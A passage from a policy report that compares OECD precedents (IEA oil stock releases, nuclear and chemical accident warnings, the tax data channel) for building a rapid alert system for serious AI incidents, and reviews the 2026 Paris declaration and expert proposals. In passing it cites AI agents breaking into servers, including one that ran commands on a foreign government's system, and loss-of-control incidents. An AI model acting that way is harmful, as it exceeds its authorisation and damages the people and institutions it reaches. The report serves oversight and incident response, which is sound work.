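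The common reporting framework is an example of the OECD's usual pace. According to Perset and colleagues, the expert group discussed the work in February, April, June and October 2024, the Working Party on AI Governance in June, and the GPAI Plenary in November. GPAI gave its written approval on 13 December. The OECD then took at least seven weeks to publish the text, although nothing was left to negotiate. The official document is dated 3 March 2025.

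Three officials from the OECD's Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Digital Technologies Division drafted the framework, and three other people gave editorial support. More may work on AIM, the OECD's incident monitor, but a duty desk would need its own team. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one person on duty at all times would take 4.2 people working 40 hours each, or five or six in practice to cover holidays and illness.

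Money is a further obstacle. If all 46 GPAI countries paid the new members' fee of €20,000 a year, they would raise €920,000, about half of what Canada spent on GPHIN in 2020–21. An on-call rota would cost much less than a staffed desk and might be enough if alerts were rare.

### The oil scheme that nobody switched on

When Arab oil producers cut supplies in October 1973, the OECD already had an emergency plan for its European members. Once ships and aircraft had their fuel, 90% of the remaining oil would go to countries automatically, in proportion to their normal consumption. The OECD's Oil Committee would give the other 10% to countries in serious difficulty. But the OECD Council had to agree unanimously to start the plan, and it never did.

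Scott, chief legal counsel of the International Energy Agency (IEA) for most of its first twenty years, tells the story in a history the agency commissioned. Nobody officially proposed using the scheme, because unanimity was unattainable. An advisory body of fifteen oil companies, on standby since 1967, did not meet either. Scott quotes Ulf Lantzke, the IEA's first executive director, who called lack of information "the really decisive element". Lantzke also thought that governments trusted the market too much and may have feared offending the exporters.

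An AI alert that needed the approval of every GPAI member could fail in the same way. The developer's home government might object, others might not want to offend it, and most would know too little to argue.

Governments quickly drew that lesson about oil. US Secretary of State Henry Kissinger proposed a new energy group in December 1973. Thirteen countries met in Washington in February 1974, and most of them, with a few others, negotiated in Brussels from March to November. They wanted to use the OECD's staff, buildings and expertise. But Scott lists several doubts about housing an operational agency there, including that people thought of the OECD as "more of a think-tank".

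They responded by creating an agency inside the OECD that did not follow the OECD's rules. The Council adopted the Decision to create it on 15 November 1974, with Finland, France and Greece abstaining. Three days later, sixteen countries signed a treaty, the Agreement on an International Energy Program, and applied it provisionally so that the agency could start the same day. A Governing Board of senior energy officials makes the main decisions, as the Federal Register (1998) explains, and most of these decisions require only a majority, with votes weighted largely by oil consumption.

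France had stayed out of the negotiations and could have stopped the Decision by voting against it, but it abstained and the others went ahead. Eleven months passed between Kissinger's speech and the signing, less than half the time the OECD took to get from a concept note on AI incidents to a published format. Scott helped build the agency and clearly admires it, but these dates don't depend on his opinion. The AI work has been slow partly because governments felt little pressure.

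### Measures that start unless governments stop them

The treaty's most useful idea for AI is the way it starts an emergency response. The *Agreement on an International Energy Program* gives the first move to the IEA's Secretariat:

1. The Secretariat finds that the group's oil supply has fallen, or will probably fall, by at least 7% of its normal consumption. It informs every member immediately.
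2. A committee of member governments meets within 48 hours to check the data, and has another 48 hours to report.
3. The Governing Board meets within 48 hours of receiving the report.
4. The emergency measures go ahead unless a special majority of the Board votes within a further 48 hours to stop or change them.
5. Members carry out the measures within 15 days.

When the oil shortfall reaches 7%, every member must cut its consumption by 7% and share the available oil. At 12%, the cut rises to 10%. The deadlines are set in hours, so weekends do not extend them, but the whole procedure can still take about three weeks.

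Under the old scheme, one country could block action by refusing, or by making it clear that it would, whereas the treaty requires opponents to assemble a large majority within two days. To guard against a timid Secretariat, the treaty also lets any member ask for a finding and, if none comes within 72 hours, take the matter to the committee and then to the Board, which can start the measures by majority vote.

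An AI service could keep the principle and shorten the times. A duty officer would send the first notice, and governments could correct or withdraw it afterwards. The 7% threshold would be difficult to copy, because nobody can measure how dangerous an escaped AI agent is in the way officials can count barrels of oil. A secretariat that sent AI alerts would have to use judgement from the start, and governments are usually less willing to delegate judgement than arithmetic.

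### Six releases of emergency oil

In practice, IEA members have relied on a more flexible method, in which they agree to put emergency stocks on the market. They have done so six times.

| Release | Event | Time from event to action | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 | Air war against Iraq begins, 17 January | Same day | 2.5 million barrels a day, partly through lower consumption |
| 2005 | Hurricane Katrina strikes Louisiana, 29 August | 4 days | 60 million barrels |
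| 2011 | Fighting in Libya stops exports, from February | About 4 months | 60 million barrels |
| March 2022 | Russia invades Ukraine, 24 February | 5 days | About 63 million barrels |
| April 2022 | Same war | 5 weeks | 120 million barrels |
| 2026 | War in the Middle East begins, 28 February | 11 days | 400 million barrels pledged |

The 1991 release was the fastest because governments had agreed on the plan six days before the bombing started, so the executive director only had to activate it. The OECD is slow to reach consensus, but it can still respond quickly if governments agree in advance. GPAI handles routine updates to its databases the same way.

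The 2026 release is the largest, at more than twice the 183 million barrels released in 2022, according to Bloomberg's *IEA to Release Record 400 Million Barrels From Oil Reserves* (2026). The war had cut exports through the Strait of Hormuz to less than a tenth of their previous level. The IEA (2026) reports that its executive director called an extraordinary meeting on 10 March and that all 32 members agreed to the release the next day. By 15 March, members had submitted national plans totalling almost 412 million barrels. In an update, the IEA (2026) said that stocks from Asia and the Pacific would be available immediately and those from Europe and the Americas from the end of March.

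Delivery took much longer. By mid-October, members had released about 330 million barrels and still had roughly 100 million to go, according to Xinhua's *IEA says total oil stock releases to exceed 400 mln barrels* (2026). Such a delay matters less for oil than it would for an AI alert, because traders react to the promise of oil as well as to its delivery, whereas a hospital gets no benefit from a warning unless it acts on it.

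The IEA reached a decision within a day of the meeting, even though it needed unanimity. But every member wanted cheaper oil, and none had to admit to a mistake. Before the decision, Japan said it would release its own stocks whatever the IEA decided, according to Bloomberg's *IEA Proposes Massive Release of Emergency Oil Stockpiles* (2026). An AI scheme should likewise leave governments free to warn others directly when the central body hesitates.

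IEA members' governments hold more than 1.2 billion barrels of this oil, and companies hold another 600 million under government orders. The agency owns none of it, but supplies the data, the meeting and the total. Even that modest role depends on national law. New Zealand, for example, passed its *International Energy Agreement Act 1976* (1976) to give ministers the powers to meet their obligations to the IEA. American law gives oil companies a limited defence against antitrust claims when they help with the agency's emergency work, since sharing supply data with rivals could otherwise expose them to such claims. AI developers that shared information about an attack might want similar protection.

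The IEA also cooperates with 14 association countries, including China and India, which do not take on the emergency duties of members (IEA, 2026). China has no such link to GPAI.

### A nuclear scale in Paris, an emergency centre in Vienna

European governments created what is now the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA) in 1958, through the Council of the OECD's predecessor. The NEA has its own steering committee and some members from outside the OECD. Two of its projects resemble the OECD's work on AI incidents.

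The first is a system for sharing reports of incidents at nuclear power plants. The NEA started it as a trial in the late 1970s, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a separate body, opened it to its own members in 1983. The two agencies now run it together. National coordinators submit reports on what went wrong and why, and the agencies restrict access so that regulators and operators can be frank. Restricted sharing is closer to what AI developers would need than a public database is, but the system is meant for learning from incidents, and a good report explains the cause, which investigators may not know for months.

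The second is the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale, which experts from the NEA and the IAEA drew up in 1990. It rates events from level 1, an anomaly, to level 7, a major accident. The IAEA asks countries that use the scale to inform it of events at level 2 or above within 24 hours. The NEA does not run that service. The IAEA also receives urgent messages about nuclear accidents. It has officers on call around the clock, and a treaty requires states to notify it.

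The 2011 Fukushima disaster showed why warnings shouldn't wait for a severity rating. Japanese regulators first rated the accident at level 4. They raised it to level 5 six days later and to level 7 a month after the earthquake, although most of the radioactive release had happened in the first weeks. Rating severity depends on facts that arrive late, so the OECD's five levels for AI incidents would have the same weakness even if governments agreed on what "serious" means.

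The nuclear incident reporting system is the closest of the four cases to an analytical project that grew into a service. Reactor safety specialists tested it before governments approved it as a permanent system. But after more than forty years it is still used for learning lessons from incidents, and emergency notification developed separately, under a treaty signed after Chernobyl. The OECD may well follow the same course with AI, refining the definitions and the severity scale while a different body handles emergency notifications around the clock.

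### Secure post for tax authorities

The Common Transmission System is the best evidence that the OECD can provide technical infrastructure for exchanging confidential data. Since 2017, tax authorities have used it to send one another data on foreigners' bank accounts. The OECD's Forum on Tax Administration commissioned the system, and the secretariat of the Global Forum on tax transparency manages it.

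The sending authority puts the data into a standard file, encrypts it so that only the recipient can open it, and uploads it. The system uses the address to deliver the file, but its operator can't read the contents. The same design would settle who else can read AI alerts sent over a shared channel, which is one of the hardest questions about such a channel. Governments could send details of an unrepaired weakness without revealing them to the OECD, though they would still have to trust it to deliver them.

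Encryption does not protect data if the recipient is careless, so the Global Forum's experts check how well a tax authority protects data before other countries send it any. Countries can also suspend transfers later, as they did after hackers stole the records of millions of people from Bulgaria's tax agency in 2019. An AI network could use both advance checks and suspension, at least for technical details.

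The tax system is much weaker evidence that the OECD could run a fast service. Governments mostly exchange account data once a year, by the end of September, for the previous calendar year. A one-day outage would delay the files by a day and harm no one. The offices it connects also have no reason to read messages overnight.

AI officials also could not simply use the existing network. It rests on a multilateral convention on tax assistance and agreements between tax authorities, which strictly limit what recipients may do with the data. Governments had accepted a duty to exchange information before the OECD built the channel. Without such a duty, a channel for AI alerts might go unused.

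### A binding duty to warn the neighbours

The OECD has already adopted binding rules on emergency warnings for chemical accidents. In November 1986, a warehouse fire near Basel poisoned the Rhine, and countries downstream complained that Switzerland had warned them late. The OECD began work on chemical accidents the following year and adopted the rules in July 1988.

The OECD's *Décision du Conseil sur l'échange d'informations concernant les accidents susceptibles de provoquer* (1988) applied to countries with a common border. If an accident happened, or was about to happen, and could cause serious damage across that border, the country where the plant stood had to send a warning message "immediately". It then had to supply:

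- the place and a short description of the accident;
- its immediate effects;
- emergency measures, taken or planned;
- the identity, quantity and physical form of the substances that might reach the other country;
- any available data for judging the likely effects there.

Countries also had to give each other the contact details of the offices that send and receive warnings. Recipients had to respect confidentiality and could use the information only to assess and reduce the damage. A plant's operator could still warn the foreign authorities directly. That rule would have suited the Medicare breach, because OpenAI knew far more about it than any government.

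A single OECD Decision covered four parts of an alert system: the commitment, the threshold, the contact points and the message content. It provided no central channel or duty staff, because neighbouring countries could call each other. It also did not set the hours when someone had to answer.

The Council repealed the Decision on 8 June 2023, but the instrument that replaced it that day keeps the duty. Governments that adhere to the new text must send an emergency warning by procedures they have agreed beforehand. If they have no agreed system, they must still pass appropriate information to the authorities that receive warnings in the other country. The new text omits the word "immediately", perhaps because the agreed procedures are supposed to settle the timing. The OECD also moved most of the detail on messages into non-binding guidance.

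The 1988 Decision covered plants that held more than a fixed amount of a listed substance, such as 25 tonnes of chlorine or 150 kilograms of methyl isocyanate, the chemical that killed thousands of people in Bhopal in 1984. In 2023 the OECD also dropped this list because of the problems that a fixed list creates, and governments now choose their own criteria, if possible together with the neighbouring country at risk. An AI threshold based on the computing power used to train a model would probably become outdated even faster than a list of chemicals.

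Countries outside the OECD can join the 2023 instrument after a review. An AI Decision with a similar clause could therefore include willing non-members such as India or Singapore.

Drafting the revision was slow. A steering group began work in early 2021 and met about every eight weeks. But once the experts had a final draft, the text passed through the parent committee and the Council in ten weeks.

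It is harder to judge how well the duty works. Governments send the warnings to each other and don't have to tell the OECD, so the organisation can't easily count those that came late or never came. The responsible committee will report to the Council on the new instrument in 2028. That would be too long to wait to learn whether an AI alert system was working.

### What an AI service could copy

| | IEA | NEA incident work | Common Transmission System | Chemical accident rules |
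|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Council Decision and treaty, 1974 | Council decision, 1957; voluntary reporting | Tax convention and agreements between authorities | Council Decision, 1988; replaced in 2023 |
| Who pays | IEA members, through a separate budget | NEA and IAEA members | Participating tax authorities | Each government |
| Contact points | Senior energy officials and national emergency bodies | National coordinators | Tax authorities | Named warning offices |
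| Hours and speed | Treaty deadlines in hours; releases took from the same day to four months | Reports after analysis; the IAEA handles emergencies | Automated, mostly annual traffic | "Immediately" in 1988; by agreed procedures since 2023 |
| Earlier work | Oil committee and an unused sharing scheme | Technical work on reactor safety | Standards on tax transparency | Studies and meetings on accidents |

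All four drew on analysis that the OECD or its predecessor had already done, which is an argument for starting with the incident monitor and the reporting framework. The analysis never led to binding duties without a separate decision by governments.

The features most worth copying from the IEA are its default rule and the advance approval that made the 1991 release so fast. Governments could agree beforehand on a few kinds of event, such as the theft of a powerful model's weights, that the duty officer may report without asking anyone. They would argue about the list for a long time, but the argument would not delay a report while an attack was spreading.

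Peer review could be more useful than its reputation for slowness suggests. An IEA group continuously reviews each member's emergency oil reserves and plans for cutting consumption, so the agency can find shortfalls before a crisis. For AI, reviewers could call each country's contact point on a Sunday night and publish how long it took to answer. The OECD has decades of experience comparing governments, and publishing the results could give officials a reason to improve their response times.

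Other features don't transfer to AI incidents. An oil shortage can be measured, and a chemical cloud reaches neighbouring countries first, but a faulty AI model may affect forty countries at once, and whoever sends the alert may not know which ones. A government short of oil can also draw on its own reserve, whereas the evidence about an AI agent is usually held by its developer.

The IEA's founders also had a common interest that governments lack on AI, because they all bought oil and the embargo came from outside the group. In an AI alert system, many of the first warnings would have to come from the United States and concern American companies. American officials would have to accept that most of the network's alerts would be about their own developers' mistakes.

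## What have governments and experts proposed, and where does the OECD fit?

Governments and AI companies now say they want faster warnings about AI incidents, but their main proposals do not specify who would send them. On 9 November 2026, at a meeting hosted by French President Emmanuel Macron in Paris, a group of them signed a declaration that calls rapid alert systems "essential" but does not name the OECD. Experts who met in Paris and London a year earlier gave the OECD's common reporting framework a clearer role, but also did not settle who should run the alerts.

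### What the Paris declaration promises

Counts of the signatories differ because the list was still growing. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) counted six countries and ten companies, as did the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), which noted that the statement was still open to new endorsements. By the next morning, the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine states (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom) and nine companies. The companies included Anthropic, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, but not Sakana AI, which is on the Canadian list. The texts also differ slightly, with verification among the most urgent aims in the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and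 the Dutch version but missing from Canada's.

The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft have committed to sharing information, but their home government, the most natural source of warnings about them, has not. Seven of the nine signatory states belong to the OECD. The other two, Bahrain and Sierra Leone, belong to neither the OECD nor GPAI, so an OECD committee could not serve the whole group without some arrangement for non-members.

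In the passage on alerts, policymakers, researchers and developers say they "are committed to information sharing, reporting and early warning systems". They want rapid alert systems to build on existing incident-response arrangements, including those for cybersecurity. They are more cautious about creating a new mechanism, recognising only the value of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help, and what its scope could be". They set no date for this work and don't say who would do it.

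| Part of an alert system | What the declaration offers |
|---|---|
| Commitment to notify | A general commitment to share information, with no deadline |
| Escalation threshold | Support for a common classification of incidents |
| Contact points | Nothing |
| Short message format | Nothing |
| Secure channel | A promise of confidential channels for whistleblowers, but none between governments |
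| Way to verify alerts | Nothing |
| Staff on duty | Nothing |

The declaration is more useful for deciding which incidents matter. Its signatories see value in sharing timely information about "serious cyber and AI control incidents" and other "precursor signals of serious harm". The Hugging Face breach would have qualified. However, the wording fits some other dangers badly. If an AI system gave hospital patients the wrong doses because of an ordinary software error, that would be neither a cyber incident nor a loss of control, although the OECD's definition of an AI incident clearly covers it.

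Developers also promised to build mechanisms for shutting models down, even during training and internal use. The promise covers only operations "within their control", which excludes copies of open-weight models that others have downloaded, so a warning about those copies has to reach the people who run them.

CeSIA, a French AI safety group, says the declaration is weak, Stanciuc reports. That is fair as far as alerts are concerned. Macron wrote the same day that participants had committed to sharing alerts better after serious incidents, but they had only promised to explore doing so. Still, several leading developers have now accepted in writing that such information should be shared among companies, among governments, and between companies and governments. An official who wants to set up a list of emergency contacts can cite that.

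### What experts recommended in 2025

GPAI and OECD.AI, the OECD's online platform for AI policy, held an expert workshop on AI incidents in Paris on 14 November 2025. The Future Society, an AI policy organisation, helped run it. The workshop contributed to a closed-door session in London on 4 December, part of the Athens Roundtable conference. According to The Future Society's *Facing the Stakes of AI Together* (2026), the conference drew 140 people, and the OECD and UNESCO were partners. In advertising the closed-door talks, the OECD named preventing and preparing for serious incidents as one of two urgent priorities.

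The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* reports that 36 experts from 12 countries took part in the London session on incidents. They came from governments, companies, universities and civil society, and included representatives of the OECD, UNESCO, national AI safety institutes and frontier AI developers. The report doesn't name them because the session followed the Chatham House rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not say who said it. The report doesn't list the Paris workshop's participants either.

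The session recommended that international institutions issue guidance on putting frameworks such as the OECD's into practice, and that they set up secure channels for incidents that affect several jurisdictions. The guidance could help with the OECD's largest omission by explaining what counts as "serious". The recommendation doesn't name an institution to run the channels.

The report also proposes a role for the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which links government institutes that test AI models. The network would establish common protocols for sharing information about incidents. The Paris declaration mentions the network only as a way to make evaluations of AI models comparable. The network could therefore be a rival to the OECD or a partner.

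The Future Society describes the recommendations as ideas that "gathered notable support" in group discussions, not as a consensus. Most participants favoured common arrangements across borders, while others doubted that countries with different risk tolerances, capacities and political interests would accept them. The OECD's presence doesn't mean that it endorsed the result. The Future Society, which campaigns for international "red lines" on AI, chose which points to include. The report is good evidence that informed people support secure channels, but not good evidence of how many do.

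Participants noted that after an incident, investigators often can't tell which AI system was involved, how it had been modified or where else it is in use. Even a perfect alert channel would not solve this problem. A health ministry could receive a clear warning about a faulty model and not know whether its hospitals use it. Participants proposed a public register of AI systems in high-stakes settings, listing each system's developer, deployer and history of changes. An official who received an alert could use the register to identify the few organizations to call.

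AI companies have accepted part of the argument. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body, wants "timely notification of actionable information to the right sets of actors" and points to aviation and nuclear energy as models. That wording leaves open whether the right actors include foreign governments. Companies also have reasons not to share information. They could face lawsuits and bad publicity, and competition law can make sharing between rivals risky. The London session suggested a legal safe harbour for safety-critical information and named the Forum as a possible place to exchange it.

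### The G20 and the United Nations

Seven weeks before the Paris meeting, leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission asked for "shared reporting of serious safety incidents". The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists them. Several are from countries outside GPAI, such as Kenya, Kazakhstan, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. They also want UN members to explore a new institution that could set standards and convene states when AI capabilities cross certain thresholds. Convening states in this way would be a different service from incident alerts, since a model can cross a threshold without any incident.

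Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, was among the signatories. His office already knew about the Medicare breach when Finland published the call on 21 September, but the Australian public did not learn of the breach until three days later. A government can sincerely support shared reporting and still want a few days to check its own case. An alert system should therefore let governments warn one another confidentially before they announce an incident publicly.

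The United Kingdom plans to raise the subject at the G20, which it will chair in 2027, Libnanews reported in *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026) on the day of the Paris meeting. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use (UK Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). The G20 includes the United States and China, so the compact could reach governments that did not sign in Paris. But "disclosure" could mean a public report months after an incident, so negotiators would have to add a duty to warn.

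On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a global framework within a year for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, as Al Jazeera (2026) reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*. The UN has the widest membership, and negotiating there would probably be hardest. Either process could use the OECD's definitions without giving the OECD any operational work, much as the G20 drew on the OECD's AI principles in 2019.

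### Three possible roles for the OECD

The OECD could host the alert service, provide the shared format and analyze incidents afterward while others send the alerts, or stay out of emergencies. The proposals differ in how much they support each role.

| Role | Support from named bodies | What is inference |
|---|---|---|
| Host of the alert service | None of these proposals names the OECD as host | The whole role |
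| Supplier of the format and later analysis | The OECD promotes its format as a way to learn from incidents; The Future Society recommends guidance on it | That other bodies would send the alerts |
| No role in emergencies | None argues for it openly; the Paris declaration leaves the OECD out | That the omission was deliberate |

The best argument for the OECD as host is that it could keep each incident in one record throughout. A duty officer could open a case, number it and send the first notice. The Secretariat could add later facts to the same record, and AIM could link press coverage to it. Nobody would have to translate one organisation's categories into another's. The OECD also has legal instruments that can bind its members, and it has hosted operational work before.

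The main objection is that the OECD lacks staff on duty and working relationships with the people who respond to emergencies, and would have to start by building both. National computer security teams already have them. An OECD system would also leave out China, which is not a member. Governments have built an operational body inside the OECD before, the International Energy Agency, but they did so during an oil crisis that was hurting all of them.

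If the OECD supplied only the format and the later analysis, each organisation could do what it already does well. Computer security teams or AI safety institutes would send the warnings, while the OECD would maintain the vocabulary and compare cases from different countries after an emergency. This fits the OECD's stated aim of consistent reporting that helps operators and policymakers learn from incidents worldwide. Its common reporting framework also leaves each country free to tailor its response. The format can spread without the OECD adding members, as the EU's use of its definitions shows.

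But officials sending alerts on a night shift will shorten the form, rename its categories and add whatever they need. If the OECD's analysts learn of these changes a year later, their records will no longer match the alerts. Canada's GPHIN had weak links with risk assessors in its own agency, and here the senders and analysts would be in separate organisations. To keep the records consistent, governments could require every alert to use the OECD's categories where they exist, and give the OECD a copy of each closed case within, say, 90 days. The system also needs someone to send the alerts, which no one has yet agreed to do.

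The case for giving the OECD no role in emergencies rests on the cybersecurity arrangements that the Paris declaration mentions. When an AI agent breaks into a server, the victim first needs what it would need after any other intrusion, which is a technical team that knows whom to call. Involving the OECD would add another organisation that has to receive, understand and forward the message. Keeping it out could also protect AIM. If the OECD handled confidential warnings, governments might press it to keep related news out of its public database.

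This argument is convincing for break-ins but much less so for other incidents. A computer security team may have no mandate to deal with a medical system that recommends dangerous doses. The Medicare breach showed that even a break-in can confuse officials whose procedures assume a malicious human attacker. The teams would also need AI categories, and would probably write their own if they didn't have the OECD's.

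Having the OECD supply the format and later analysis has the clearest support and needs the fewest new decisions. Governments could still make the OECD the host later if nobody else would do the job.

### A gradual path from submissions to a drill

The OECD could move towards either of the two active roles in five steps. Only the first, open submissions to AIM, is an announced OECD plan. The others are inferences from what AIM lacks and from the London session's support for secure channels and exercises.

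| Step | Who must decide | What it adds | Where it could stall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open submissions | The OECD Secretariat, probably after GPAI members comment | Incidents that journalists haven't covered | Money for moderators |
| Authenticated government submissions | The OECD and each participating government | A known sender who vouches for the report | Secrecy laws and fear of embarrassment |
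| Contact list | Each government for its own entry; the OECD or another body as keeper | Someone to call at night | Rivalry between agencies and outdated numbers |
| Secure channel | Participating governments together | Confidential technical details | Disputes over who runs it and who can read it |
| Drill | Any willing group of governments | Measured response times | Reluctance to reveal failures |

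Before accepting open submissions, the OECD would have to settle some of the choices set out in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, above all who may submit, whether they may stay anonymous and what happens to a report afterwards. A moderator could check that a submitter is real and give the company concerned a day or two to reply before publication. Open submissions wouldn't produce alerts, because nobody would be on duty to send them. The OECD has yet to accept any submissions, so progress towards alerts may already have stalled at the least demanding step.

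To authenticate its submissions, each government would name an office and give it a pair of digital keys. The office would sign each report with its private key, and recipients would use the matching public key to check that the report came from that office and that nobody had altered it. A signature wouldn't show whether the report is accurate, so the form would still need a line stating how certain the reported facts are.

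Australia could have used such a system to report the Medicare breach nine days before the public announcement, but only if the report stayed hidden from the public at first. AIM would therefore need a restricted section, which is a big change for a database that has always been open. Each government would also have to check whether its reporting laws let it share what companies have told it.

A shared contact list for GPAI's 46 countries would need 46 entries, whereas arranging contacts separately between every pair of countries would take 46 × 45 / 2 = 1,035 bilateral arrangements. Countries outside GPAI could join the list with almost no extra work.

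It is difficult to choose which office to list. The Future Society notes that AI safety institutes have much of the technical expertise but cannot enforce anything and depend on developers' voluntary cooperation. Regulators often lack that expertise, though they do have enforcement powers. A sensible entry would give two phone numbers, one for a computer security team that answers at any hour and one for an AI specialist whom that team can call, even at night. Developers should be on the list too, so that a victim like Hugging Face could ask each of them whether an agent was theirs.

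The Paris signatories could make a secure channel the "cooperation mechanism" they have agreed to explore. An existing cybersecurity network would fit their wording better than a new one at the OECD, and reusing one would save time. Governments would still have to agree on who may read messages, what recipients may do with them and whether companies can send them directly. The last point matters because OpenAI's warning to Australia went to a public mailbox.

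Setting up a channel also does not oblige governments to use it. They would still need to commit to notifying, set an escalation threshold and keep staff on duty, and they could complete every technical step on this path without agreeing to do any of these things.

**A drill** is the last step in the sequence, but governments could run a simple one as soon as they had a contact list. Participants at the London session heard that many organisations have never tested their response plans, and that the necessary skills and relationships take years to build.

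The Medicare breach would make a good script. A developer finds in its old logs that one of its agents ran commands on a foreign government's server two months earlier. The organisers would measure how long the developer takes to reach the right person abroad, how long that government takes to warn the others, and how many of those governments can say within a day whether they run the same software. Governments might accept published average times before a ranking by country. The organisers should announce the week but keep the hour secret, because otherwise everyone would be waiting at their desks.
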